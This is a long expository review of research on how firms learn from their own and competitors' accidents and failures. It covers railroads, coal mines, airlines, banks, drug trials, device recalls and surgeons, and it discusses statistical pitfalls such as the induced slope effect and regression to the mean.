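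The evidence conflicts on how an accident's severity affects learning. In Madsen's coal data, a minor accident lowered the chance of a fatal one at the same mine by only 7%, and the effect disappeared after a year. strategy+business reports that launch organizations also learned little from near misses and small failures. In the year before the Columbia disaster, the shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of insulating foam during launch, and NASA investigated only minimally because the mission had succeeded. After the same kind of foam loss destroyed Columbia, investigators conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes an analysis that is a little more hopeful about large airlines but also warns that near misses "may masquerade as success".

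Kim and Miner's banks, however, learned more from other banks' near-failures than from their outright failures. For thrifts, there was no such difference. One possible reason is that rivals can keep watching a bank that recovers and see what rescued it, whereas a collapse shows them only what went wrong. More severe events get more attention, but if this explanation is right, milder ones may provide more usable information, at least when other firms hear about them.

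Haunschild and Sullivan looked at the variety of events' causes rather than the events' severity. They sorted the causes of each airline's events into 23 categories and calculated an index that rises with the number of categories and with how evenly the causes are spread among them. Two mechanical errors and one pilot error score 0.64, while one mechanical, one pilot and one maintenance error score 1.10. Airlines whose individual events had more varied causes went on to have fewer events. An increase in variety of one standard deviation, a typical difference between airlines, was associated with about 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, and with 1.66 fewer when they measured variety across all of an airline's recent events.

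An executive they interviewed gave an example of how this could work. A pilot at his airline took off without de-icing the aircraft and had an accident. Within a year, the airline's mechanics forgot to replace covers on another aircraft's two engines, which both lost their oil in flight. Either event alone looks like individual carelessness, but together they led the airline to notice that its culture put on-time departure first and that both the pilot and the mechanics had been in a hurry.

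An industry's accidents are more varied than any one airline's, which is a reason to study other firms' accidents. But Haunschild and Sullivan measured only the variety in an airline's own events. Their measure of variety across events also has a correlation of 0.82 with the number of events, so it is hard to tell whether airlines benefited from varied experience or just from more of it.

### Four routes from an accident to a safer railroad

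None of these results shows how a lesson gets from one firm to another. Baum and Dahlin returned to the freight railroads with this question. Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours?*, again using data from 1975 to 2001, distinguish four pathways by which a railroad can learn from failures:

1. It analyses its own accidents.
2. It imitates what other railroads did after theirs.
3. It adopts recommendations that a third-party agency made after investigating a particular accident.
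4. It follows new regulation that came out of a third-party agency's study of accident patterns across the whole system.

They found that railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own, and that third parties' recommendations helped more than their analyses. Most importantly, recommendations and regulation "mediated" learning from others, meaning that others' accidents affected a railroad's safety through those channels. If an accident in Ohio made a railroad in Texas safer, it was largely because an agency investigated the accident and told railroads what to change, or changed the rules.

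Dahlin and Baum conclude that learning from failure is too important to leave to organizations alone. Their finding implies that others' accidents may have a large total effect, but that little of it may come from managers studying a rival's accident and correcting their own firm. The same may be true in coal mining, where the effect on other mines was strongest after regulators had time to act.

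The finding that others' accidents matter more than a railroad's own can be consistent with the coal figures, where the effect of a single accident was about 30 times larger at the same mine than at others. A firm has few accidents of its own and may have dozens of others to learn from, so a small effect from each can add up to more than a large effect from one.

### How a regression can find learning that never happened

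Researchers who observe organizations from the inside are much less optimistic about learning from failure than those who analyse accident records. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, cite Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of their organizations' failures deserved blame. They usually answered 2 to 5%, but said that their organizations treated 70 to 90% as blameworthy, so many went unreported. She and Anita Tucker also found that hospitals did not learn from the problems their nurses met every day. Bennett and Snyder argue that part of the disagreement comes from a fault in the regressions run on accident records.

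The fault is easiest to see in a firm that has an accident every fourth year and never changes. An analyst who does not know this regresses the firm's accidents on its earlier safe years and its earlier accidents. Over eight years, the best-fitting equation is:

*Chance of an accident* = −0.2 + 0.3 × *earlier safe years* − 0.9 × *earlier accidents*

| Year | Earlier safe years | Earlier accidents | Accident this year | Chance according to the equation |
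|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No | −20% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | No | 10% |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | No | 40% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | Yes | 70% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | No | −20% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | No | 10% |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | No | 40% |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | Yes | 70% |

(A straight-line equation can produce a chance below zero, although that is impossible.) The firm had one accident in the first four years and one in the next four, but the analyst would conclude that each accident cuts its later risk by 90 percentage points and that each safe year makes it more complacent.

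The problem remains when accidents come at irregular intervals, as real ones do. Each run of safe years ends with an accident, so among years with the same number of earlier accidents, the accident always falls in the year with the most safe years behind it. Safe years therefore appear to raise the risk, and the estimated effect of each earlier accident has to be negative to bring the estimated risk back down. Bennett and Snyder call this the induced slope effect.

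They demonstrated this with random data. In one series of 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure, the regression estimated that each earlier failure lowered the chance of another by 3.1 percentage points, about three times the true risk. The result was statistically significant. They then generated 1,000 such series, and most gave significant results, although chance alone should produce them only about 5% of the time.

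The test fails because it assumes that the effect of a chance event eventually dies away. In a running total, a failure never drops out, so an unlucky start affects every later value. Statisticians call this property a unit root, and it means the usual thresholds for significance no longer apply. Using a firm's age instead of its count of successes does not help. Bennett and Snyder tried this variant too, and mention two examples of it: Haunschild and Sullivan's work, and Desai's *Learning to learn from failures* (2016), which studies how railroads' operating experience affects their response to accidents.

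In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder tested the standard regression on records from American liver transplant centres between 1989 and 2011, counting a death within a day of surgery as a failure. The regression showed that centres with more past failures did better later. But when Bennett and Snyder replaced the real deaths with randomly assigned ones, the apparent learning was about twice as large.

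The remedy is to count only failures within a recent window of fixed length and leave out successes. This method correctly detected no learning in random data, and it recovered the right amount when a small amount of learning was built into the data. It detected no learning in the transplant records. A death in the previous operation was associated with a risk 0.74 percentage points higher in the next one, on a base of about 1.1%, and deaths in the nine operations before the previous one made no difference.

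This does not show that transplant centres fail to learn. The centres performed a transplant about every nine days on average, so ten operations cover roughly three months. A hospital might need longer than that to find a cause and retrain its staff. A run of deaths may also reflect a temporary problem, such as a shortage of experienced surgeons, that would hide some learning. Bennett and Snyder write that their results do not rule out learning from failure, and that the controls in earlier studies may reduce the problem, though they did not rerun those studies.

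The critique has since won its journal's annual best paper award (Zenger, 2026, *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*). The award committee wrote that scholars often trust large samples more, but that qualitative studies of this subject are more informative unless researchers apply the remedies.

### Trends, chance and survivors

Bennett and Snyder's simulations concern a firm's own failures. A rival's accident does not end the firm's run of safe years, so the induced slope does not directly distort *c*, the coefficient for vicarious learning. But the count of others' accidents can only rise over time, and many other things that make an industry safer also increase over time, so *c* may partly reflect their effects.

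Suppose ten identical firms each have ten accidents in the first year, and better equipment then cuts every firm's accidents by 10% a year. No firm pays attention to the others. By the start of the second year, any one firm's nine competitors have had 90 accidents between them, and that firm has nine during the year. By the start of the third year, its competitors have had 171, and it has 8.1. The relationship is exactly linear, with one fewer accident a year at the firm for every 90 accidents among its competitors. An analyst who left out the equipment would attribute the whole improvement to vicarious learning.

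Haunschild and Sullivan measured the experience of other airlines by the total number of miles that all airlines had flown, which contains no information about other airlines' accidents. This is the main difficulty with the claim in their abstract that generalist airlines, those with many types of aircraft, learn from outside factors such as the experience of others. Across the full sample, total miles had no significant effect. Among generalists, each doubling of the miles went with about two fewer events per 100,000 departures. In a stricter test that compared each airline only with itself, the figure was about five, although these airlines averaged only 2.8 events. An effect that large suggests that the variable reflected everything else that changed over those years. Haunschild and Sullivan acknowledge that it probably captures better technology and new regulation as well as learning.

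Their paper mentions one case where a warning failed to pass between airlines. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France had not made them. The two airlines were unusually similar in that only they flew the Concorde.

Analysts can remove shared trends by giving every year its own term in the equation, but then they cannot separate the effect of others' accidents from the effect of a firm's own. Within a year, a firm's count of others' accidents is the industry total minus its own count. If the industry had ten accidents, a firm that had two of them saw eight elsewhere, and a firm that had none saw ten. Analysts can solve this by weighting others' accidents by how relevant they are to each firm, as Kim and Miner did by separating local from distant failures.

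Chance can also look like learning. Suppose that 100 identical firms each have a 10% chance of an accident every year. About ten have one this year, and about one of those ten has another next year. The ten firms' accident rate has fallen by about 90%, but only to the same rate as the other 90 firms. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It could affect the railroad results, because a railroad with an unusually high accident rate is likely to move back towards its normal rate whatever it does. An analyst might then attribute the improvement to lessons from other railroads.

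Haunschild and Sullivan considered whether regression to the mean explained one of their findings, that errors of a given type became rarer after an airline had experienced them. The pattern appeared only for accidents with a single cause, and they argue that regression to the mean would have affected accidents with several causes too. Their argument is reasonable, but it covers only that finding.

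Researchers add firm effects to make comparisons fairer, but these cause a related distortion when each firm has few accidents. If a mine operates for 11 years and has its only fatal accident in the sixth, its rate is one accident in six years up to that point and zero afterwards, because it had only one. The distortion is small for a transplant centre with hundreds of operations, but it could be large for mines or small airlines.

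Studies of survival must also account for selection. Suppose a region has 50 weak banks, each with a 20% chance of failing in a year, and 50 sound ones, each with a 2% chance. The average risk in the first year is 11%. After five years, only about 16 of the weak banks remain, compared with 45 of the sound ones, and the average risk has dropped to 6.8% even though no bank has changed anything. An analyst who could not tell weak banks from sound ones would see survival improve as local failures accumulated.

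### Which findings hold up

The launch results are the most vulnerable to Bennett and Snyder's critique, because Madsen and Desai's model includes running totals of both successes and failures. Launch organizations may well learn from their own failures, but it is doubtful how large the effect is and whether they learn more from failure than from success.

Madsen's coal results are somewhat more reliable. The fall in risk at the same mine disappeared after about five years, whereas a mere artefact of mines having one accident each would have lasted for as long as the mine stayed open. The much smaller effect at other mines is less certain, since national trends in technology and regulation could produce it.

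Kim and Miner's comparison of failures with near-failures is the best evidence of vicarious learning. A general improvement in banking would not obviously make one kind of event look more useful than the other. Selection and competition would make failures look more useful, the opposite of what they found, because a failure removes a weak bank from the sample and leaves its customers to its rivals, while a recovery does neither. Their finding that local events were more useful than distant ones is weaker evidence, because selection and the loss of competitors are also local.

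Dahlin and Baum's result about third parties has the same problem with trends, because recommendations and rules also accumulate over time. It agrees with the timing in the coal data, but both studies could have this fault. Even so, neither gives much support to the idea that firms improve mainly by studying their rivals' accidents for themselves.

Studies of rivals' accidents that apply Bennett and Snyder's remedy are hard to find. A stronger design would compare two groups of firms in the same industry over the same months: those exposed to the cause of a rival's accident and those not exposed to it. If the accident involved a certain valve, general progress would make both groups safer, but only the firms with that valve would have a reason to improve more. Researchers would also need the date of any new rule about the valve, to separate learning from compliance.

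## Event studies: what rivals do after one announced failure

Drug development comes close to this design. When a company abandons a drug in clinical trials, the date is usually public, and other companies' projects differ in how much they have in common with the failed one. An event study compares firms before and after a dated event like this. A difference-in-differences study also subtracts the change among less exposed firms. Suppose that after a rival's failure, the share of exposed firms that change a practice each year rises from 10% to 18%, while among unexposed firms it rises from 10% to 13%. Three of the eight percentage points are probably due to other changes in the industry, which leaves five that the failure may explain.

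Exposure to a single announcement begins on a known day, and researchers can treat it as over after a few months, whereas a running total of accidents keeps growing as technology improves. Comparing exposed firms with other firms still misleads if something else happened only to the exposed firms at about the same time.

### Matching drug projects to rivals' failures

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied about 10,640 drug projects that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014, counting a drug once for each disease it might treat. Phase II is usually the first real test of whether a drug works in patients. Estimates of the average cost of a phase II trial range from $13 million to $80 million, and only about 16% of projects that start phase II win approval in the United States. Companies can watch each other closely at this stage because they must register their trials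 and usually announce when they end a project.

Krieger matched projects by disease and by how the drugs work. Drugs for the same disease compete for the same patients. Drugs that act in the same way on the same biological target, a molecule in the body, test the same idea about treatment, even if they are for different diseases. Krieger counted a rival's failure only if the failed project had reached phase II and no drug with its target was yet on the market for its disease. The project exposed to the news had to be in phase II at the time, and the two projects had to have entered phase II within ten years of each other.

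He then estimated how the news changed a project's exit rate, which is the chance that the firm drops it in a given quarter:

*Exit rate* = *Usual rate* × exp(*d* × *Disease only* + *b* × *Both* + *t* × *Target only* + *Year*)

The usual exit rate depends on the disease and on how long the project has been in phase II. *Disease only*, *Both* and *Target only* describe what the failed project shared with this one. Each equals 1 for two quarters after a failure of that kind and 0 at other times. The equation therefore compares an exposed project with projects for the same disease that have been in phase II equally long, without a recent related failure. The coefficients are exponents of *e*, so a coefficient of 0.739 multiplies the exit rate by about 2.09.

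| What the failed project shared | Coefficient | Change in exit rate | Exits per 100 projects in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recent failure | – | – | 2.4 |
| Disease only | −0.048 | −5% (not significant) | 2.3 |
| Target only | 0.158 | +17% | 2.8 |
| Both | 0.739 | +109% | 5.0 |

The last column applies the changes to the average exit rate of 1.2% a quarter. Firms became more than twice as likely to drop a project after the most similar kind of failure, but about 95 in 100 such projects were still running six months later or had moved on to the next phase. Some of those still listed as running were in fact inactive. When Krieger also counted a project as dropped if it had stopped reporting progress, the average exit rate rose to 4% a quarter, and the proportional response to failures was about the same. By that measure, roughly 16 in 100 projects would end within six months of a closely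 matched failure, compared with 8 in 100 otherwise.

Similarity matters here, as it did for American banks, which gained more from local failures than from distant ones. When Krieger grouped all rivals' failures together, the response disappeared, because failures that shared only the disease far outnumbered the others. A study that adds up every accident in an industry could miss learning for the same reason.

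### The lesson and the commercial gain

A rival's failure also gives other firms a reason to continue, because it leaves them more of the market. Competition affects whether firms abandon projects. *Competition and Attrition in Drug Development*, a dissertation that models how firms respond to each other's research choices, attributes 8.4% of all abandoned projects to strategic withdrawal, and as much as 35% for some diseases.

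A rival's failure can benefit a firm commercially and can also warn it about its own technology, and Krieger's categories help to separate these two effects. If the failed drug was for the same disease but had a different target, the firm gains commercially but learns little about its own technology. On average, such failures had no measurable effect on whether firms dropped their projects, but where a project had few competitors, firms became significantly less likely to drop it. If the failed drug had the same target but was for a different disease, the firm gets the warning without the commercial gain.

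When both are shared, the two effects work in opposite directions. If they added up, the coefficient would be about 0.11 and the exit rate would rise by 12%. It rose by 109%, so a failure in the same disease must be a much stronger warning than one in a different disease. This makes medical sense, because patients and doctors accept side effects in one illness that they would not accept in another. Krieger adds that managers may simply notice the closest failures more.

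Firms also gave less weight to a single failure when they could expect more evidence soon. A target-only failure raised the exit rate by about 88% when there were no more than five other projects on the same target, but by about 16% when there were more than five. Waiting may be sensible, since each firm can learn from its rivals' trials without running them itself, but every firm that waits also keeps giving patients a drug that may not work.

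Phase II failures of any kind had no significant effect on exit rates among projects in phase III, the last and largest trials before approval. Krieger's explanation is that these firms already have substantial evidence of their own, much as a plant with a long record should rely less on other plants' data. But managers who had already spent heavily on a drug and did not want to hear bad news would behave the same way, and exit rates cannot distinguish the two explanations.

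### Learning or coincidence

Two firms testing the same idea might also fail independently at about the same time, each discovering from its own patients that its drug doesn't work. Conter and Ion (2025) find that drug projects increasingly cluster on the same targets, which has made their approval outcomes more correlated. This clustering makes a rival's failure more informative, but it also makes such coincidences more common.

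Krieger checked in several ways whether the exits were a coincidence. The exit rate did not rise in the three quarters before a rival's announcement, as it might have if both projects had been deteriorating together. The response was about as large among projects in their first six quarters, most of which would not have had final results, because the median phase II trial lasts ten quarters. It also held when he left out projects close to the end of their own trials. These checks make coincidence an unlikely explanation for most of the effect. It could still explain some of it, because safety boards review interim results and can stop a trial early.

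Some companies have also given their own reasons for stopping trials. In 2018 Incyte announced the failure of a cancer drug that blocked the enzyme IDO. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug "in the context of the failure of a competitor's trial". Bristol-Myers closed three trials of an IDO drug it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition, citing emerging data on IDO.

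Ending a trial is a change of practice, since the firm stops spending money and treating patients. Krieger estimates that without learning from rivals, firms would have ended 129 fewer projects, about 5% of all exits, and kept trials going for another 1,683 project-quarters, at a cost of more than $2 billion in research spending. His data do not show whether the firms were right to stop, because nobody knows which of the abandoned drugs would have worked.

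### Recalls as an opening for competitors

Medical device makers respond differently to a rival's recall than to their own. In *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, Ball, Macher and Stern (2019) used Food and Drug Administration records of device approvals and recalls from 2003 to 2015 to measure how long firms took to bring out their next product. They left out minor recalls, such as those for small labelling errors. A firm's own recall slowed its new products in the affected line. A competitor's recall led other firms to bring out incremental products sooner, both in that line and in related ones.

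In 2005 Guidant recalled several implantable defibrillators, devices that shock a failing heart back into rhythm, after patients died. It then went six years without submitting another new defibrillator for approval, while its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted new models in quick succession. Ball and colleagues argue that retreat is unlikely in this industry because gross margins are so high, often above 80%.

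These firms submitted devices faster, but that is poor evidence that they learned anything about safety. A competitor might have hurried out a new model because it had found and removed the same defect, or because Guidant's customers were suddenly available, and approval dates would look the same in either case. Incremental devices are similar to ones already on the market, so a firm that hurries could repeat the recalled design's weakness. A better test would be whether competitors with the same component inspected it, redesigned it or recalled their own devices.

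### Breaches at other companies

Computer breaches are more like accidents, because rivals' natural response is to strengthen their own defences. In *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance: Evidence from Data Breaches*, Ashraf (2022) found that after breaches at peer companies, firms that had not been breached reported fewer material weaknesses in internal control. A material weakness is a flaw in a company's checks on its financial reporting that could let a serious error through. The result also held for information technology weaknesses alone, which are more closely related to the cause of a breach. After the peer breaches, the firms were also more likely to have a cybersecurity expert in top management.

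Appointing an expert is the clearer sign of a change inside the company, although firms may also do this to reassure investors. The fall in reported weaknesses is harder to interpret. Companies may have repaired their controls, or managers and auditors may have looked less hard or judged borderline flaws more leniently. A breach elsewhere seems unlikely to make them more lenient, so repair is the likelier explanation. But a firm could improve its accounting controls and still leave customer records exposed. Fewer successful attacks on the unbreached firms would be stronger evidence of better security.

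### Copying the offence

An accounting scandal can lead other firms to copy the misconduct rather than avoid it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Evidence on Contagion in Management of Earnings* (2015) describes a study of what happened after companies restated their earnings, meaning that they corrected profits they had already published. Firms in the same industry or metropolitan area became more likely to begin manipulating their own earnings. Rajgopal, one of the researchers, told Accounting Today that these firms often used the same method as the first company, such as misstating revenues. In one case reported by CFO, the healthcare company America Service Group admitted to manipulating almost $2.5 million over five years, and within two and a half months three firms in its industry had begun to manage their earnings.

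These firms did learn from other companies' experience. Outsiders can learn from a restatement how an accounting trick worked, how long it went unnoticed, and that it eventually failed. Firms did not copy the trick when regulators disciplined the restating company or investors sued it. The copying also disappeared from 2003 to 2005, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened American rules on company accounts, but there was some sign that it returned between 2005 and 2008.

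*The Deterrence Effects of Vicarious Punishments on Corporate Financial Fraud* used 604 matched observations of listed Chinese firms from 2002 to 2008 and found that firms were less likely to commit fraud after the authorities punished others in their industry. But undetected fraud leaves no record, so a firm that had learned to hide its fraud better would also look deterred.

*Punish One, Teach a Hundred* avoids much of this problem by measuring something firms do openly. Chinese companies often guarantee other borrowers' loans, which is legal unless the guarantee is fraudulent. After the authorities punished a state-owned company for fraudulent guarantees, other state-owned companies in the same area cut their guarantees by more than state-owned companies elsewhere and by more than private companies nearby. The comparison with private companies helps rule out a local recession, which would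 have affected them too. According to Chicago Booth's report on an early version of the paper, the nearby state-owned companies reduced their guarantees relative to total assets by 2.4% and were 43% more likely to move to a more independent board. Their share prices rose by 1.5% in the 15 days after the news.

The companies cut their guarantees, so they changed what they did as well as what they disclosed. It is less clear that they learned anything about their own risks. Companies everywhere could read about the punishment, but those nearby reacted more strongly, especially where chief executives had more reason to worry about their careers. Seeing a neighbour punished seems to have affected these managers more than the information alone did. Fear of punishment can make a firm safer, but it works best on conduct that the authorities can see and already forbid, and accidents often have causes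 that the authorities can't see and haven't forbidden.

### What these designs leave out

Drug trials are an unusually favourable setting for learning from rivals' failures. The law requires firms to disclose much of what they are testing, failures are hard to hide, and a firm that stops its own trial in response saves the cost of finishing it. Acting on most safety lessons instead means spending money to repair something that has not yet failed. A strong response among drug companies therefore doesn't imply a similar one among airlines or chemical plants.

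All these studies also begin with a public failure, so they cannot show how firms respond to near misses that only a few people know about, or how many useful warnings never left the firm that had them. Even public failures may get little notice if they are small. *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development*, a regression study of biotech projects, suggests that firms pay too little attention to less conspicuous failures, although studying them could prevent more expensive ones later.

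Event studies use short windows to isolate a response, so they don't show whether it lasts. Krieger found that the reaction to the most similar failures was over within six months. A short window is no drawback when the response is to end a trial, because a firm rarely has to make that decision again. But staff have to carry out a new inspection routine every week for years, and a study that ended after two quarters would count the routine as a success even if they dropped it in the third.

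Researchers can also date the end of a project far more easily than a change made to fix it. If a firm responded to a rival's failed trial by changing the dose or choosing different patients and continued its project, Krieger's data would show no response. A chemical plant that rewrote a procedure after an explosion elsewhere might leave no public trace of the change. It would then look the same as a plant whose managers briefly discussed the explosion and decided it could not happen to them, and researchers would usually have to observe both plants from inside to tell them apart.

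## Experiments and field observation: how people explain away others' failures

The people who decide whether an accident elsewhere is relevant to their firm may include a safety manager who reads the report, an engineer who knows the equipment, or an executive who would have to pay for any changes. Psychologists have studied how people explain failure in general, and a few researchers have studied how they do so at work. The evidence is mixed. Heart surgeons seem to have benefited from their colleagues' failures, but staff at a well-run factory found reasons to disregard a warning.

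### Seventy-one heart surgeons

KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, followed 71 surgeons in Massachusetts from October 1999 to September 2009 as they took up a new form of coronary bypass. The surgeon routes blood around a blocked artery while the heart is beating, which takes more skill than the older method of stopping the heart and restarting it. KC and colleagues analysed 6,516 of the new operations and counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards. About 3% of patients died this way, or roughly three per surgeon over the ten years.

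For each operation, they counted the surgeon's own earlier successes and failures with the new method, and those of other surgeons at the same hospital. They then estimated how each count related to the patient's risk of dying, adjusting for the patient's age and illnesses, the surgeon, the hospital and the month. The last column below applies their estimates to a patient whose risk would otherwise be 3%.

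| One more earlier event | Coefficient | Patient's risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's own success | −0.00727 | 2.98% |
| Surgeon's own failure | 0.1709 | 3.54% |
| Colleague's failure | −0.0354 | 2.90% |

Surgeons did worse after their own failures and better after their colleagues'. On these figures, a failure harms the surgeon's own later results about five times as much as it helps any one colleague's. A death would therefore make the hospital safer overall only if at least six other surgeons, each with as many patients as the surgeon who failed, learned from it.

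KC and colleagues did not directly test the contrast between own and others' failures, so it is less secure than it looks. They compared surgeons' own failures with their own successes, and colleagues' failures with colleagues' successes. Neither the second comparison (*p* = 0.08) nor the estimate for colleagues' failures alone was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The study also uses the running totals that Bennett and Snyder criticized. The artefact they described would make a surgeon's own failures look beneficial, so it cannot explain the study's finding that they were harmful. A more plausible alternative is that the surgeon was going through a bad period, since several deaths close together would then have a common cause. The estimated benefit from colleagues' failures could instead reflect improvements at individual hospitals, because the month terms remove only statewide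 improvements. If one hospital improved its intensive care over the decade, its surgeons' patients would have become safer while the count of past deaths there kept rising.

### Blaming the person

KC and colleagues explain their results with attribution theory, which concerns how people assign causes to events. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on the people themselves. In one experiment they describe, people read out speeches that the researchers had assigned at random. Listeners knew this but still tended to think the readers held the views in the speech. In another, observers rated basketball players as less capable when they had been assigned to a badly lit court.

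A surgeon whose patient dies can blame the patient's condition, often with some justification, and see no reason to operate differently. Other surgeons are more likely to think the surgeon made a mistake. KC and colleagues argue that this gives other surgeons a reason to find out what the mistake was, so they can avoid it.

But blaming the person can also stop people from looking further. The theory distinguishes effort, which people can control, from ability, which they tend to regard as fixed. A surgeon who thinks a colleague prepared badly may prepare more carefully, but one who thinks the colleague is simply clumsy has no reason to change anything. KC and colleagues also suggest that people study others' failures because they want to go on seeing themselves as competent. The same wish could lead them to conclude that they are already better than the person who failed, which is much easier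 than studying the failure.

KC and colleagues acknowledge that they could not identify the mechanism and did not know what surgeons had heard about each other's cases. A hospital might also have changed its procedures after a death, which would have improved every surgeon's results there, regardless of what they thought of the colleague involved.

The results from KC and colleagues suggest that a firm's response to its own accident depends partly on who remains in charge. They speculate that the firm may learn little if the managers responsible for a failure keep their jobs, but that replacing them puts people who watched the failure from outside in charge. Everyone at a competitor also watched from outside, so if the pattern they found among surgeons carried over to firms, competitors would be well placed to learn from an accident, at least once they knew what had happened.

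### Distancing through differencing

*Distancing Through Differencing*, by Cook and Woods, describes people who were also looking at someone else's failure but learned little from it. The case is a chemical fire that broke out during maintenance on a process machine in the clean room of a large factory that made high-technology products. Safety systems detected the fire and automatically put it out by shutting off the flow of chemicals to the machine.

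The company was effective by almost any standard, yet its managers, safety officers and workers took a narrow view of an event that should have warned them. They concentrated on how the place, people, organization and circumstances differed from their own, though only some of these differences were real. Cook and Woods call this way of dismissing others' accidents "distancing through differencing."

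No two events match in every detail, so anyone who wants to find a difference can. The features of the fire most likely to matter elsewhere were general ones. People were doing maintenance on equipment fed with reactive chemicals, and they depended on an automatic system to catch a mistake. A site with similar machinery would share both features, but someone who asked only whether the same people could make the same error on the same machine would miss them.

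This is one case at one company, so it shows that capable people can dismiss a useful warning, but not how often they do. It also differs from the surgeons' case in ways that may explain the different result. The surgeons did the same operation in the same hospital, which left them few differences to point to, and a patient had died. The factory's safety systems had worked, so staff could take the fire as evidence that they were well protected. KC and colleagues cite research by Dillon and Tinsley (2008) suggesting that organizations often fail to learn from near misses as well as from failures.

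People may struggle to see themselves in a firm that has had a disaster. According to Ohio State University's *Hindsight bias could hide real lessons of Columbia accident report expert says*, Woods, who advised the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, warned that hindsight bias might lead people to misread its report. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. Woods thought the report's recommendations could help other organizations as well as NASA. But a reader who knows that falling foam destroyed the shuttle may think NASA's decisions were so obviously wrong that no sensible company would make them. NASA's managers had to judge the danger of the foam after earlier flights had returned safely.

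### Does rivalry make dismissal more likely?

The people in Cook and Woods's case worked for one company, and dismissing a warning from inside it would not have won them sales. Competitors have more reasons to dismiss each other's accidents. They know less about what happened, can point to more visible differences, and may need to tell customers that their own products are safe. A manager who has repeatedly given that assurance might find it awkward to ask for money for an inspection that implies the opposite.

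But rivalry could also make people more willing to learn. Admitting that they could have had the same accident as a colleague can embarrass the colleague, their shared manager and the department that wrote the procedure. Engineers can criticize a competitor's design without offending anyone at work. KC and colleagues also suggest that another person's failure gives people a chance to stand out by solving the problem. That incentive should be at least as strong between firms.

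In the surgeon study, KC and colleagues added failures at other hospitals to their equation and found that these had no significant effect. This is only weak evidence that surgeons don't learn from failures at other hospitals, because the comparison had little chance of detecting an effect. Once the equation accounts for the month, the surgeon's own failures and those of the surgeon's colleagues, very little independent variation remains in the count of failures elsewhere.

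Evidence from earlier cases is also mixed. NASA's centres reportedly dismissed each other's lessons, while some drug companies dropped projects after a direct rival's failure. But the drug companies knew fairly precisely what had failed, and stopping saved them money. So rivalry alone does not prevent learning, but it may when the facts are vague and acting on them is expensive.

An experiment could separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of knowing less about a competitor's accident. Researchers could give safety managers the same accident report, tell half of them that it came from another plant in their own company and half that it came from a competitor, and ask what each manager would inspect. If the managers who were told it came from a competitor proposed fewer inspections, the difference would be due to the source, because both groups would have the same information.

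### What practitioners report

Accident investigators recognize this behaviour. *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015) is a guide by a project group of the European Safety, Reliability and Data Association (ESReDA), whose members included engineers and researchers from power companies, public agencies and research institutes. It lists three obstacles to learning from others. First, people feel that they operate differently, and by implication better. Second, they worry about their reputation or their company's. Third, much of what there is to learn depends on context, and any written account of a complex system leaves some of that context out. Readers therefore have to work out what the event would look like in a different plant, which is hard even for those who want to learn from it.

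Poor investigations make it easier to dismiss another firm's failure. ESReDA warns that many investigations stop at the direct cause, such as a failed part or an operator who skipped a step, without examining what allowed it. Managers may prefer a technical explanation because an organizational one would implicate them. If a report blames one operator's carelessness, another firm can reply that its own operators are careful. Many more firms would have to consider whether they do the same if the report explained that the firm had cut its maintenance budget and that supervisors tolerated shortcuts under pressure to produce.

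*The gift of failure* (Carroll and Fahlbruch, 2011) introduces a collection of research, including work on a hospital whose departments each drew different lessons from one serious incident. Some groups had decided what to change before the official investigation began. If departments within one organization can disagree about what an incident means, competitors working from a press release are likely to disagree too.

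People can also accept that a lesson is correct and still decide that it is somebody else's responsibility. ESReDA cites a study of the Swedish railways in which almost one in five of the accident board's recommendations led to no corrective action. The people interviewed mainly said that the organization receiving the recommendation thought it had no authority to carry it out, or that the wording did not make clear what needed to change. Someone could give either reason and still accept that the accident was relevant.

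ESReDA's guide is based largely on its members' experience and on published cases, so it is better evidence that these obstacles exist than of how common they are. Its suggestions for detecting them are practical, and include asking whether staff can name a recent incident at another site that led them to change a procedure or a piece of equipment, and listening for people who say that something couldn't happen to them "without an accompanying explanation". The second test rightly excludes people who do have an explanation.

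### When dismissal is reasonable

Some differences between firms are real, and a safety department has limited time. Carroll and Fahlbruch ask whether every event needs equally deep analysis, and whether every event should lead to recommendations even when investigators understand it poorly. Changes can also have side effects. One contribution to their collection describes how, in air traffic management, risk moved elsewhere after people acted to reduce it.

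If a firm heard of 200 events a year at other companies and spent 40 hours fully reviewing each one, the reviews would take 8,000 hours a year, the work of more than four full-time employees. If only ten of those events had causes that the firm shares, 95% of that time would go on events that don't concern it.

If someone first spends an hour on each report, the firm can concentrate on the likelier ones. Suppose this quick check wrongly rejects one of the ten relevant events and lets through 38 of the 190 irrelevant ones. The firm then has only 47 events to review in full, and the total falls to 2,080 hours, about a quarter of the original figure. Dismissing most reports is therefore sensible if the quick check is any good. Rejecting every event at a company with a different culture or a worse reputation would save even more time, but it could easily exclude all ten relevant events.

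### A test for relevant differences

A better way to check whether another firm's accident is relevant is to name the feature that sets one's own firm apart and work out whether the accident would still have happened if the other firm had shared it. If it would have, that difference is no reason to dismiss the accident.

Many of the differences people commonly cite between their own firm and one that failed are easily shown not to exist. A low injury rate is one example. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, although ESReDA notes that the refinery had very good results in occupational safety, which covers hazards such as slips and falls. A competitor that took comfort from its own low injury rate would have been citing something the refinery also had.

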